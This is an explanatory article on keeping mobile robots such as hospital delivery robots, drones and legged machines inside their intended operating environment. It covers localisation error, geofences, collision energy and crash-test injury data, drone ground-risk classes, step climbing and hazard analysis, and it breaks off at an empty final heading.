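# Restricting robot mobility and keeping machines inside their intended operating environment

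## What does it mean to keep a robot inside its operating environment?

A mobile robot travels under its own control. Examples include driverless warehouse trucks, robot vacuum cleaners, drones, four-legged inspection machines and self-driving cars. A factory arm bolted to the floor can hurt only people who come within its reach, so a fence deals with most of the danger. A mobile robot takes its hazards with it, and may arrive at a staircase, a road or a crowd that nobody considered when assessing its risks. Much of the engineering and law on mobile robots therefore concerns keeping each machine in the places and conditions for which its makers built and tested it.

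A robot's mobility is its ability to change place, which is made up of its speed, its range and the obstacles it can cross. Aethon's T3, for example, is a hospital delivery robot that drives under a cart, lifts it and takes it to another department. Its data sheet gives a top speed of 0.76 metres per second, a slow walk, and a running time of nine hours on a charge. It can cross a sill 12.7 mm high and a gap of about 32 mm, and it can climb a slope of 1 in 12. Nine hours at top speed comes to about 25 km, so the car park and the next street are well within its range. But an ordinary kerb would stop it, because it is about ten times as high as the sill the robot can cross.

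The operating environment is the set of places and conditions in which a robot's makers and owners intend it to work. Aethon specifies interior use for its T3 robot. Hospitals narrow this further. Mercy, an American hospital group, tells patients in *Meet TUG* that its delivery robots use the halls and elevators but stay out of patient rooms and some other patient areas. The specification for Omron's *LD Series*, a family of indoor transport robots, calls for air between 5 and 40 °C and a floor free of water, oil, dirt and debris. Omron also tells users to avoid smoky areas and notes that direct sunlight can set off false alarms in the safety laser.

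Engineers of automated cars call a written specification of this kind an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. An ODD covers the conditions a system was designed to operate in, including limits on geography, weather and time of day, and any road features that must be present or absent. The term has since spread to aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that people use it loosely, sometimes for the conditions a designer would ideally expect and sometimes for the conditions an engineer can write down. A hospital, for example, can write "dry floor, ground to fourth storey, lifts in service", but it will never list everything about a corridor that the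 robot's software depends on. Dario and colleagues also note that a system outside its ODD may perform worse without causing an accident. Leaving the ODD is still a problem, because the evidence that the machine is safe no longer applies.

Containment is the set of measures that keep a robot inside its permitted area, including after a fault. Judging whether containment works requires deciding what counts as leaving that area. The robot's centre point is a poor measure of this, and the usual one is its footprint, which is the ground area covered by the robot, its load and any extended arm. A T3 robot without a cart turns within a circle 126 cm across. The largest cart it may carry measures 112 by 81 cm, or 138 cm from corner to corner, so if the boundary were drawn for the empty robot, the cart's corners could cross it as the robot turned.

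COVR's *Test mobile robot arm to limit the range of motion* (2021), a test protocol from a European project on robot safety, treats any part of the robot, arm or load outside the allowed area as a hazardous situation. Testers send the robot to a destination beyond the boundary, with the arm extended as far as it will be in real use, and check whether the footprint stays inside. To ensure that the instruments catch brief crossings, the protocol sets a minimum sampling rate of 4v/d, where v is the robot's speed and d is the tolerated overshoot. At 1.1 m/s and 5 cm, that is 88 readings a second.

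### Three ways of being out of place

Most obviously, a delivery robot can end up in the wrong place by driving there. This can happen because somebody enters the wrong destination, the position estimate is off, or a wheel jams and pulls the robot to one side. The remedy in these cases is containment, using a closed door, a raised sill, or a boundary on the robot's map combined with brakes that act in time.

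People can also move a robot out of its operating environment. A porter might push a stalled robot through a fire door to clear the corridor, or a technician might unload it on the wrong floor after a repair. A safeguard that cuts the motors can't prevent this, because the robot isn't moving under its own power, and a bollard at the exit may even block its way back. Robotics papers call the task of working out where the robot is after such a move the kidnapped robot problem. *Robot localization in a mapped environment using Adaptive Monte Carlo algorithm* (2025) ranks it as the hardest form of localisation because the kidnapping can happen at any moment. It helps to have a way to detect the move and a rule that the robot stays put until software or a person has established where it is.

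A robot can also end up outside its operating environment without moving, because its surroundings change. A burst pipe may wet the floor, or low winter sun may shine through a window into the laser scanner. Position checks, fences and map boundaries do not help, because the robot is still where it should be. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, the vehicle must detect that the defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by putting itself in a minimum-risk condition.

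In practice, these causes can combine. For example, water on the floor makes the wheels slip, the slip corrupts the position estimate, and the robot drives through a boundary that its software still places two metres ahead. Even a good containment system does not give a hospital a way to detect wet floors.

### How a robot estimates its position

A boundary on a map is useful only if the robot has a decent estimate of its own position and heading on that map. Producing this estimate is called localisation, and the simplest method is dead reckoning, which uses only the movement of the wheels. A sensor on each wheel counts N ticks per revolution, so a wheel of radius r travels 2πrn/N in n ticks. On a robot with one drive wheel on each side, the average of the two distances gives the forward travel, and their difference divided by the spacing of the wheels gives the change in heading. The software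 adds each small movement to the last, so errors from slipping wheels, uneven floors and sensor noise accumulate, as *Autonomous Multi-Robot Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Healthcare Delivery and Diagnostics* (2025) explains for a healthcare robot. Careful calibration can keep the drift small. In *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?*, Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot (2025) measured an error of 0.20% of the distance travelled, or 2 m per kilometre, for a car with a wheel sensor and a gyroscope to measure turning. The error grew when they pulled the handbrake in snowy bends to make the car skid. Even at 0.20%, a T3 that drove its full 25 km could finish some 50 m from its estimated position. Heading errors are especially troublesome because an error of just one degree puts a robot almost 90 cm off to the side after 50 m of corridor.

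To cancel the drift, the robot needs an external reference, which indoors is usually a stored map. A laser scanner measures the distances to the walls, and software searches the map for the position that would give the same distances. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) achieved results comparable to those from a full laser scan using only sixteen distances and the robot's own motion readings. The error of map matching does not grow with distance, and Slamtec's *Hotel delivery robot user manual* gives it as 5 cm. However, the software can place the robot in the wrong corridor, because identical corridors produce identical readings. In *Improving Indoor Localization Accuracy by Using an Efficient Implicit Neural Map Representation* (2025), AMCL, a widely used matching program, failed completely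 on some of the test recordings. Outdoors, robots can use satellite positioning, which has an error of a few metres under open sky and more beside tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. Corrections from a reference station on the ground can reduce the error to centimetres, but the signals are mostly too weak to use inside a hospital. Many robots combine methods. In *Mobile Robot Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025), the wheel estimate drifted steadily while an indoor positioning system jittered without drifting, and merging the two reduced the error to 1.1 m, which is accurate enough to find the right ward but not to stop at the top of a staircase.

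### The order of preference among safety measures

Safety engineers rank safety measures, and the European Union has written their ranking into its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must first eliminate hazards through the design of the machine or, where that is impossible, minimise them. The manufacturer must then take protective measures against the risks that design could not remove, and only then inform users about any remaining risk. Design comes first because protective devices can break and users may not read the manual, whereas a hazard that has been eliminated requires neither maintenance nor caution.

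A speed limit can be part of a robot's design or a protective measure. If the motor and gears cannot push the robot past walking pace, the limit is part of the design, and no software fault can remove it. If the robot can go faster but slows down when a scanner detects a person, the limit is a protective measure, and it is only as reliable as the scanner and its software. Similarly, a robot that cannot climb a 2 cm sill needs no software to keep it from leaving through a doorway that has one.

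Under the EU regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The manufacturer must provide both protective measures if the risk assessment calls for it. A hospital can hardly fence off its corridors, so a delivery robot there has to rely largely on detection. *Intended use*, from the manual of the Danish transport robot maker MiR, describes a robot with safety features for spaces without perimeter guards, but still restricts it to indoor industrial sites where the public has limited access.

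Geofences are harder to classify. A geofence is a boundary that exists only in coordinates or on the robot's map, though on a screen it looks like a wall. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that the company's robot cannot reliably detect descending staircases, loading docks or open pits. It tells customers to put up physical barriers there, typically bollards at stairs, and not to rely on "forbidden zones", MiR's name for keep-out geofences. Those zones are not safety-rated, meaning nobody has certified them as dependable enough to protect people. A localisation error or a blocked wheel can take the robot into one. This kind of geofence is therefore useful for routing traffic, but a risk assessment should not count it as protection at the top of a staircase. A geofence with its own well-tested position source could count as a real protective measure, and drone makers have little choice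 but to try this because they cannot put physical barriers in the air.

The last measure is the user manual. MiR's *Foreseeable misuse* warns owners against several uses, including operating the robot outdoors, outside the areas where it was set up, or around bystanders who have had no instruction. These warnings are sensible, but they do not physically prevent misuse. The EU regulation requires a manual for autonomous mobile machinery to describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. The manufacturer must also design the machine to prevent foreseeable misuse that would create a risk. For machines whose behaviour develops through learning, EU law also requires that the control system not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space", which a written instruction cannot ensure.

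### Two claims about mobility

By this ranking, cutting a robot's speed, range or climbing ability is attractive because it can remove a hazard at the source. It also makes the robot less productive, since a slower robot delivers fewer carts. Whether the added safety justifies that loss depends on two claims.

One claim is that more mobility means more potential damage. A faster robot hits harder, a robot with more range can get to more people and property, and one that climbs can reach places where nobody took precautions because nobody expected a robot. The other claim is that more mobility makes behaviour less predictable. A robot that goes further meets more situations that its designers never tested, and a fast one has less time to deal with them. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) notes that the faster a robot moves, the more images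 per second its recognition software needs. At ten images a second, a T3 at full speed covers less than 8 cm between images, while a drone at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m.

Limiting the damage a robot can do is different from making it predictable, though people often conflate the two. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) finds that a typical owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot tell where it will go next, and that small changes to a room may alter its path drastically. Yet it puts the maximum damage at an average of a few hundred dollars per robot. A train is heavy, fast and able to cross a continent, but anyone can foresee its path because the rails fix it. The Roomba also counts against the claim that restricting a robot's mobility makes it predictable, since it is slow and never leaves the house but is still hard to predict.

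## How do speed and range change the damage a robot can do?

Doubling a robot's speed more than doubles the damage it can do. The robot then carries four times the kinetic energy, needs more than twice the distance to stop, and can reach four times as much open ground before anyone intervenes. These figures follow from basic physics, but engineers need crash tests to find out what the energy does to a person.

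### Energy, stopping distance and reachable area

A moving robot has kinetic energy, which the brakes, a wall or a person must absorb when it stops. This energy equals the work the motor did to get the robot moving. Accelerating a mass m at a constant rate a takes a force ma, and the robot reaches speed v after a distance v²/2a, so the work (force times distance) is ½mv². A 50 kg robot therefore carries about 56 joules (J) at 1.5 m/s, an adult's walking pace, and 225 J at 3 m/s, a jogging pace. Speed matters more than mass, because a robot that is twice as heavy but half as fast carries half the energy.

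Stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time t, while the sensors and software detect a person and the brakes engage, the robot keeps moving at its full speed v and covers vt. It then brakes with deceleration a and travels another v²/2a before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 2 m/s², the total is 1.3 m at 1.5 m/s and 3.75 m at 3 m/s.

Suppose somebody steps out 1.4 m ahead of the robot. At 1.5 m/s it stops just short of them. At 3 m/s it covers 1.5 m before its brakes engage, so it hits them at full speed. Doubling the speed therefore turns no impact into a 225 J impact, a much bigger difference than the energy formula alone implies. The stopping-distance formula also gives the highest speed at which a robot can stop within the floor it can see. With 2 m of clear floor that speed is 2 m/s, and with 4 m it is only 3.1 m/s.

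Speed also affects how many people a stray robot could reach. A robot that strays onto open ground at speed v could be anywhere within a radius vT after time T, an area of π(vT)². After one minute, that area is 2.5 hectares at 1.5 m/s and 10 hectares at 3 m/s. In a suburb with 5,000 people per km², those areas hold about 130 and 510 people. After the same minute, a drone flying at 25 m/s could be anywhere within 7 km², an area that holds about 35,000 people at that density. Most of these people are in no real danger, since the machine follows only one path, but nobody can predict which of them it will meet.

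Speed and time have the same effect on the area a stray robot can reach. If an operator notices the robot in 30 seconds instead of a minute, the area shrinks as much as it would if the robot moved at half the speed, and deliveries aren't slowed. Walls also help, because a robot in a corridor can only go forwards or back, so doubling its speed only doubles the length it can reach.

Range matters if nobody intervenes, because the battery then limits how far the robot can travel. The T3 hospital robot's 25 km range would in theory let it reach any point in an area of almost 2,000 km², but it would be stopped by the first kerb, long before its battery ran out.

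### How a collision injures a person

A robot that hits a person who is free to move does not pass on all its energy, because the person recoils and the robot keeps some of its motion. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses the two masses and the robot's speed to calculate the energy passed on. If a robot of mass m moving at speed v hits a stationary person of mass M and the two then move together, the collision absorbs ½ · mM/(m + M) · v². For a 50 kg robot at 3 m/s, that is 138 J with an 80 kg adult and 52 J with a 15 kg child, though the child takes about twice as much energy per kilogram. A robot ten times as heavy would pass only 66 J to the child at the same speed, so for a light person who is free to recoil, a robot's speed matters more than its weight.

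But a child with a wall behind them cannot recoil, so the child's body and the robot's bumper have to absorb the full 225 J, and the robot's full weight counts again. The motor may also keep pushing. Safety standards distinguish brief contact, where the person can pull back, from prolonged contact, where the person is trapped. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* that prolonged contact is harder to control in a place like an airport than in a workshop. They also list hazards such as wheels rolling over feet and clothes catching on protruding parts. One of their examples is a powered wheelchair, which can weigh up to 250 kg.

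The force on the body depends on the distance over which the collision absorbs the energy. Absorbing 50 J over 2 cm takes an average force of 2,500 N, while over 10 cm of padding it takes 500 N. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* treats human tissue as a spring and calculates the highest safe speed from the force at which contact starts to hurt. If that force is F, the stiffness of the tissue is k and the combined mass term mM/(m + M) is μ, the speed is F/√(μk). Stiffer parts of the body therefore require slower robots. Salvini and colleagues caution that a limit based on pain does not prevent injury in every situation.

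Shape matters too, because a corner concentrates the force on a small area. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports tests on stand-ins for the human hand, using three shapes of impactor and effective masses of 3 to 9 kg. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the probability of the more common type of injury was 20% with the mildest shape and 54% with the worst. Limiting the speed to 1 m/s reduced the probability for the worst shape to 25%, so switching to the mildest shape helped about as much as halving the speed limit. In a second series of tests, the worst shape still caused this injury in 17% of cases below 0.5 m/s. Engineers cannot yet look up a safe energy for every shape and body part. According to *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), there are still few injury thresholds expressed as energy, and earlier ones did not cover glancing blows.

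### Crash tests with pedestrians

Most published injury data come from industrial robot arms, which are lighter than mobile robots and often faster. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Paez-Granados and Billard tested a mobile robot at a Swiss car-crash facility. The robot weighed 60 kg on its own, like a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. They drove it along a rail into a child dummy (15 kg, the size of a three- to five-year-old) and an adult male dummy (81.5 kg) at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest speed represents an adult walking at 1.6 m/s into a robot coming the other way at 1.5 m/s.

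For blows to the child's head, the head injury criterion, a score based on how sharply the head accelerates, was 10 at 1.0 m/s, 44 at 1.5 m/s and 549 at 3.1 m/s. From 1.5 to 3.1 m/s, the robot's energy roughly quadrupled, but the score rose twelvefold. A score of 549 corresponds to a 14% chance of serious injury, compared with the 5% that the car industry accepts. The chance of serious chest injury at 3.1 m/s was higher still, at 32% with the 60 kg robot and 51% with the 133 kg one, but there was no significant risk at 1.5 m/s or below.

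The adult dummy was struck on the lower leg. The chance of a broken shin bone was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 15% at 1.5 m/s and 33% at 3.1 m/s, and the risk is higher for people over 70. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the impact below 1.5 m/s can reduce injury risks to below 5%. This can only apply to the more serious injuries, because the risk of a broken shin, which their scale counts as moderate, was already 7.7% at 1.0 m/s.

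The harm from a fall depends much less on speed. When the dummies fell to the concrete floor after a collision, serious head injury was possible in 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed. The tests cannot show how often people would fall, because a dummy does not step to regain its balance as a person might. Older people are less able to do this. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a 73-year-old parking attendant alleges that a Starship delivery robot reversed into her in 2023 and knocked her down. She says she suffered a fractured spine, while the police officer who attended recorded a cut on her arm.

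Paez-Granados and Billard also fitted a computer model to their head impacts to explore other designs. In the model, making the robot heavier than 20 kg hardly changed the risk to a child's head, though the risk dropped sharply below 10 kg. The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so by the formula for shared energy, going from a 20 kg robot to a 200 kg one raises the energy passed to the head by only about 12%. A rubber covering reduced the head injury score by up to 93%. In the model, the 5% limit for skull fractures in children was a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. A speed limit on the robot doesn't limit the child's speed, so a child walking towards a robot moving at 1 m/s can still reach that closing speed.

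These figures come from 19 impacts, and the probabilities for children are based largely on scaled-down data from adults. But they are consistent with the earlier tests that Salvini and colleagues cite, in which robots of 80 to 200 kg hit dummies of six- and ten-year-olds at 0.55 and 1.66 m/s with a low probability of even minor injury. Together, the tests suggest that a direct blow to a child who is free to recoil becomes likely to cause serious injury at a speed between 1.5 and 3 m/s.

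More recent tests also check whether the robot detects people. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), testers measured the collision forces of cleaning robots intended for a park and an underpass, and placed obstacles in front of them. In the park tests, the robot's camera detected a dummy of a standing five-year-old but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The stopping-distance formula doesn't apply when the robot misses an obstacle, because the robot never begins to react.

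### Size, speed and exposure in one table

Aviation authorities have combined these factors for drones. JARUS, an international group of such authorities, publishes a method called SORA for assessing the risk of a planned flight. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added SORA version 2.5 to the European Union's official guidance, while keeping version 2.0 in force. The operator first looks up the flight's ground risk class, which reflects the danger to people below, in a table in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The table has the drone's size and top speed along the top and the population density down the side.

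| People per km² | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 (suburbs) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

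Under SORA, a 1 m drone with a top speed of 25 m/s is in ground risk class 5 over a suburb, and an 8 m drone with a top speed of 75 m/s is in class 7. A drone must be within both the size and speed limits of its category, so a small but very fast drone is classed with larger drones. The operator must also base the class on the most crowded part of the planned flight area and the buffer around it. SORA has separate rules for keeping the drone from flying beyond that buffer.

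A class 7 crash would hit about 100 times as many people, on average, as a class 5 crash. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives the area in which a crashing drone could hit somebody as 6.5 m² for the first column, 65 m² for the second and 650 m² for the third. Each column multiplies the area by ten, and each row from "under 5" downwards multiplies the population density by ten. Either step adds one class, so the classes form a logarithmic scale of how many people a crash would hit. At 5,000 people per km², an area of 6.5 m² contains 0.03 people on average, and an area of 650 m² contains about three.

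Speed enlarges this area because a crashed aircraft slides. EASA's formulas assume that a winged drone comes down at a shallow angle and then skids until friction has removed most of its energy. The length of the skid follows from the same formula as a robot's braking distance, v²/2a, where a is the deceleration from friction. For an 8 m drone weighing 200 kg, the formulas give a skid of about 108 m and a danger area of about 600 m² at 75 m/s. At half that speed, the skid is 27 m and the area about 190 m². A multirotor drone that drops steeply hardly skids, and EASA lets its operator calculate a smaller area and use the matching column.

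Speed has little influence in this table on how badly a person is hurt. UK CAA's *M2* explains that SORA assumes most impacts are lethal, except those from gliding drones of up to 1 m and sliding drones with less than 290 J. Drones of up to 250 g with a top speed of 25 m/s are in class 1 wherever they fly. Such a drone carries at most 78 J in level flight at that speed. *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans* reports that one group of researchers took a higher energy, 95 J, as the threshold for serious head injury.

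Impact energy limits do not transfer well from one machine to another. EASA describes 290 J as a non-lethal limit for blows to the limbs. The 60 kg robot in the Swiss crash tests had 288 J of kinetic energy at 3.1 m/s, and its blow to the child's chest had a 32% chance of causing serious injury.

### Where speed and range matter less

More mobility does not always mean more damage. In the SORA table, emptying the ground reduces the risk more than switching to a smaller and slower aircraft does. The top row covers "controlled ground", where the operator makes sure that only people involved in the flight are present. An 8 m drone there is in class 2, three classes below a 1 m drone over a suburb. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) also account for people's exposure in their method for construction sites, described in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic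 Systems Deployment*. They rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed to it, how likely it is to occur, and whether they could avoid it. A longer range increases the risk only if it brings the robot to more people or to something fragile.

Slow robots can also be dangerous. Robot lawnmowers move at walking pace or less, but they carry blades. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, researchers placed dead hedgehogs in front of various models. In all but one case, the mower had to touch the animal to detect it. Some models then turned away without doing damage, while others caused injuries, especially to smaller hedgehogs. The danger comes from the blade and poor detection, and almost none of it from the mower's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy also matters little when a hospital robot spills a corrosive cleaning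 fluid or slowly presses a patient against a door frame.

A robot can do harm even while standing still. A delivery robot that breaks down in front of a fire exit can hold up an evacuation. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a milder case, in which several robots from the company Coco rerouted at the same time and blocked a pavement. Salvini and colleagues point out that stopping suddenly in a dense crowd is also risky, because the people behind may walk into the robot.

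In other accidents, the energy that injures people comes from another vehicle. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A 75 kg passenger on a bus moving at 30 km/h has about 2,600 J of kinetic energy, more than eleven times as much as a 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s. Lowering the robot's top speed would not have reduced the passenger's energy, and might have kept the robot in front of the bus for longer.

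## Why is a more mobile robot harder to predict?

Designers can predict a robot's behaviour well if they know which situations it will meet and have tested it in them. More mobility makes this harder because it adds situations. A longer range exposes the robot to more kinds of floor, people and objects, and a higher speed leaves it less time to notice and correct a mistake. The ability to cross obstacles has the most abrupt effect, since a few extra centimetres of climbing height can let the robot past a kerb, threshold or staircase that would otherwise stop it.

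As a robot meets more kinds of conditions, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of conditions. On one hospital ward, a delivery robot might meet two kinds of floor, three kinds of traffic (people on foot, wheelchairs and trolleys) and two kinds of lighting. Any floor can occur with any traffic and any lighting, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, few enough to test in a day. Outdoors it might meet six surfaces, eight kinds of traffic and five kinds of light and weather, or 240 combinations. That is twenty times as many combinations, from less than three times as many conditions.

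How much new ground a robot covers affects its predictability more than how far it travels. Suppose a robot meets an event nobody planned for once every 1,000 km on average. A T3 hospital robot that drives 25 km a day has a 2.5% chance of meeting one each day, and in a fleet of 100 there is a 92% chance that at least one robot does. But those robots drive the same corridors every day, so after a few months their owners have seen most of what happens there. A robot that covers the same distance on unfamiliar streets keeps meeting new situations.

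*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same problem in statistical terms. Developers often assume that the data a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training and test data. This assumption is fair in a controlled setting, but it gets weaker as machines do more work without supervision, because their surroundings become less predictable and the designers may not even know what those surroundings will be.

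A faster robot has fewer chances to correct a wrong estimate. If its sensors see 5 m ahead and its software updates the plan every half second, it gets ten updates before it reaches an obstacle at 1 m/s, but only three at 3 m/s. It also strays further between updates. In half a second, a heading error of 5° moves it 4 cm off course at 1 m/s and 13 cm at 3 m/s, enough to hit a door frame it should have cleared by 10 cm. Whether it hits the frame may then depend on a worn tyre or a slow processor. People have less time to move while a fast robot crosses a room, but this helps little if the robot replans twice a second.

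A robot that can climb stairs can reach whole floors that would otherwise be closed to it. Designers of a robot that cannot climb can ignore the floor above, but if it can climb, they have to consider people on the stairs, falls down the stairs and everything on the other floors. In a six-storey hospital with 3,000 m² on each floor, the ability to climb increases the area the robot can reach from 3,000 to 18,000 m², even if its speed and battery stay the same.

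### The force it takes to climb a step

Consider a wheel of radius r that carries a load W and has just touched the edge of a step of height h. To get up, the wheel must pivot about that edge. Its load pulls down at a horizontal distance of √(2rh − h²) from the edge, which follows from Pythagoras, and so holds the wheel back. A horizontal push F at the axle acts at a height of r − h above the edge and tips the wheel forwards. The wheel starts to rise when the two turning effects are equal:

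F = W · √(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

A wheel with a radius of 10 cm needs a horizontal push of 0.48 times its load to climb a 1 cm step, 0.75 times for a 2 cm step and 1.7 times for a 5 cm step. At 9 cm, the push has to be almost ten times the load. At 10 cm, the axle is level with the edge of the step, so the push has no leverage and no horizontal force is large enough.

The grip of a robot's tyres limits how hard they can push it up a step. A rubber tyre on a dry floor can push with about 0.7 times the load it carries, a ratio called the coefficient of friction, μ. If the robot has four equally loaded wheels and drives only the rear pair, the highest step its front wheels can climb is r(1 − 1/√(1 + μ²)), or 1.8 cm for a wheel with a radius r of 10 cm. If the motor drives the front wheels too, they grip the edge and pull themselves up, and the limit rises to 2rμ²/(1 + μ²), or 6.6 cm. On a wet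 floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the two limits fall to 0.4 cm and 1.7 cm. The climbing ability on a data sheet therefore applies only to a certain kind of floor.

Speed also helps a robot climb. Lifting a robot by 5 cm takes as much energy as its kinetic energy at 1 m/s, so a sill that stops it at a crawl may not stop it at full speed, although the impact wastes much of the energy. The angle of approach matters too, because a robot whose left wheel reaches the sill first tends to swing left. A 3 cm sill might therefore let the all-wheel-drive robot through on a dry day, stop it on a wet one and turn it sideways on a third. Robots are least predictable near the limit of what they can climb, so sills on the robot's route should be well below that limit and boundary sills well above it.

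Steps are also much easier to go down than up. A robot needs almost no force to roll off a 12 cm kerb, but if it has 10 cm wheels it can't simply drive back up.

Poor climbing ability contains a robot only where steps or other obstacles block its way, and builders have spent decades removing steps for wheelchair users. American accessibility rules limit door thresholds to half an inch (12.7 mm) and most wheelchair ramps to a slope of 1 in 12. The T3 has the same limits, so it could get from the ward to the road through an accessible entrance and down a dropped kerb.

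### Tracks, pivoting suspensions and legs

Engineers have several ways to get a robot over obstacles higher than a wheel's radius. A tracked robot has a belt that slopes upwards at the front like a ramp. It can climb a step if the ramp is higher than the step and the robot's centre of mass passes the edge before the robot tips over backwards. Mars rovers have a rocker suspension, which connects six wheels with pivoting arms. One wheel can rise while the others stay on the ground and push it against the obstacle, so the rover can climb rocks higher than a wheel's radius. Starship's delivery robots also have six wheels and can climb kerbs.

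The formula doesn't apply to a leg, because a leg puts the foot on top of the step. The height it can climb depends on the leg's length and strength and on the robot's balance. Boston Dynamics gives 30 cm as the maximum step height for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. That is more than twice the height of an ordinary kerb and well above the height of a step in a public staircase, which is about 18 cm. A humanoid that can use ordinary stairs must also be able to climb about 18 cm, so a kerb or door sill won't stop it.

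Some legged robots also have considerable range. AGIBOT, a humanoid maker in Shanghai, set a Guinness World Record with a two-legged robot that walked from one Chinese province into another, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai accelerates push to build global robotics powerhouse* (2026). In October 2026 the Chinese broadcaster CMG held a climbing contest for robots on Mount Tai, which visitors climb by a stone stairway of several thousand steps. Legs also add uncertainty when a robot loses power. On level ground, a four-wheeled robot stays upright, but a two-legged one usually falls, and where it lands depends on what it was doing at that moment.

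### Searching for hazards outside the robot's job

Safety engineers look for dangerous situations through hazard analysis, a structured search that starts while the machine is still being designed. The usual methods start from the machine's tasks. Engineers apply a list of guidewords to each task, such as "omission" (the machine fails to do the task), "commission" (it does the task when it should not), "early" and "late". For each combination, they ask what could go wrong and who might get hurt.

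*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes a guideword-based hazard analysis of a robot waiter at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot was to take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. Over six sessions in 2011, the team used the guidewords to find many internal faults, such as a gripper that lets the cup slide out, but learned little about the room. When they considered a robot that crosses the room too fast, they could not say how serious this was without knowing whether it would hit a chair or a child, and the method did not prompt them to think of either.

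Dogramadzi and colleagues separated mission interactions from non-mission interactions. Mission interactions are the encounters that the job requires, which for a robot serving drinks are with the customer, the bar and the drink. Non-mission interactions are any others that a designer could reasonably foresee but would not expect often, such as with a puddle or a dog. They concluded that dealing with non-mission interactions may account for most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. A driverless train has very few of them, because the railway keeps other things off the track.

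This distinction explains why mobility makes a robot so much harder to predict. If a robot waiter gains a longer range or a pair of legs, its mission interactions stay the same, because it still only serves drinks, but its non-mission interactions grow with every room it can enter. A hazard analysis based on the job would look as complete as before but cover a smaller share of what the robot will encounter.

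Dogramadzi and colleagues proposed a method that begins with the surroundings, called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis. Its guidewords are categories of things that a robot might sense:

- The background consists of terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions such as temperature, and anything else that belongs to the setting.
- Obstacles can be points, lines, surfaces or solid volumes. Solid ones may be fixed, movable or already moving without a purpose.
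- Agents are things that move with a purpose, which means automatic machines, other robots, animals and humans.

For each category, the analysts list examples from the place where the robot will work. They then write down how the robot interacts with each example, how that could fail, what the consequences would be and which safety measures would help. The categories are abstract because a list of named objects would never end, whereas every object has some shape and either moves or does not. The scheme is therefore complete only at the level of categories. A glass door counts as a surface obstacle, for example, but the analysts still have to remember that the café has one. Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that their choice of categories is arbitrary and that its value depends on whether it helps people think.

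The first trial with outsiders was in September 2011, when a group of four spent less than two hours applying the method to the robot waiter. Their entries included the following.

| What the robot meets | What could go wrong | Consequence | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or broken glass on the floor | It slips | It could fall over | Travel slowly, and detect and avoid irregularities on the floor |
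| Errors in its wheel-based position estimate | It loses its place | Inaccurate localisation | Recalibrate at every stop, and detect and avoid irregularities on the floor |
| A doorstep | It falls | It hits people or damages property or its own sensors | Choose a place without small steps, or add a sensor that looks at the floor |

The doorstep is the most revealing entry, because the original design assumed a flat floor with no stairs and the group found the hazard in an afternoon's workshop. The trial is still weak evidence for the method. The group needed help from the method's inventors and ignored one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill in. No second group analysed the same robot with the older guidewords in the same time, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the new ones.

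### The cleaning robot that left the shop

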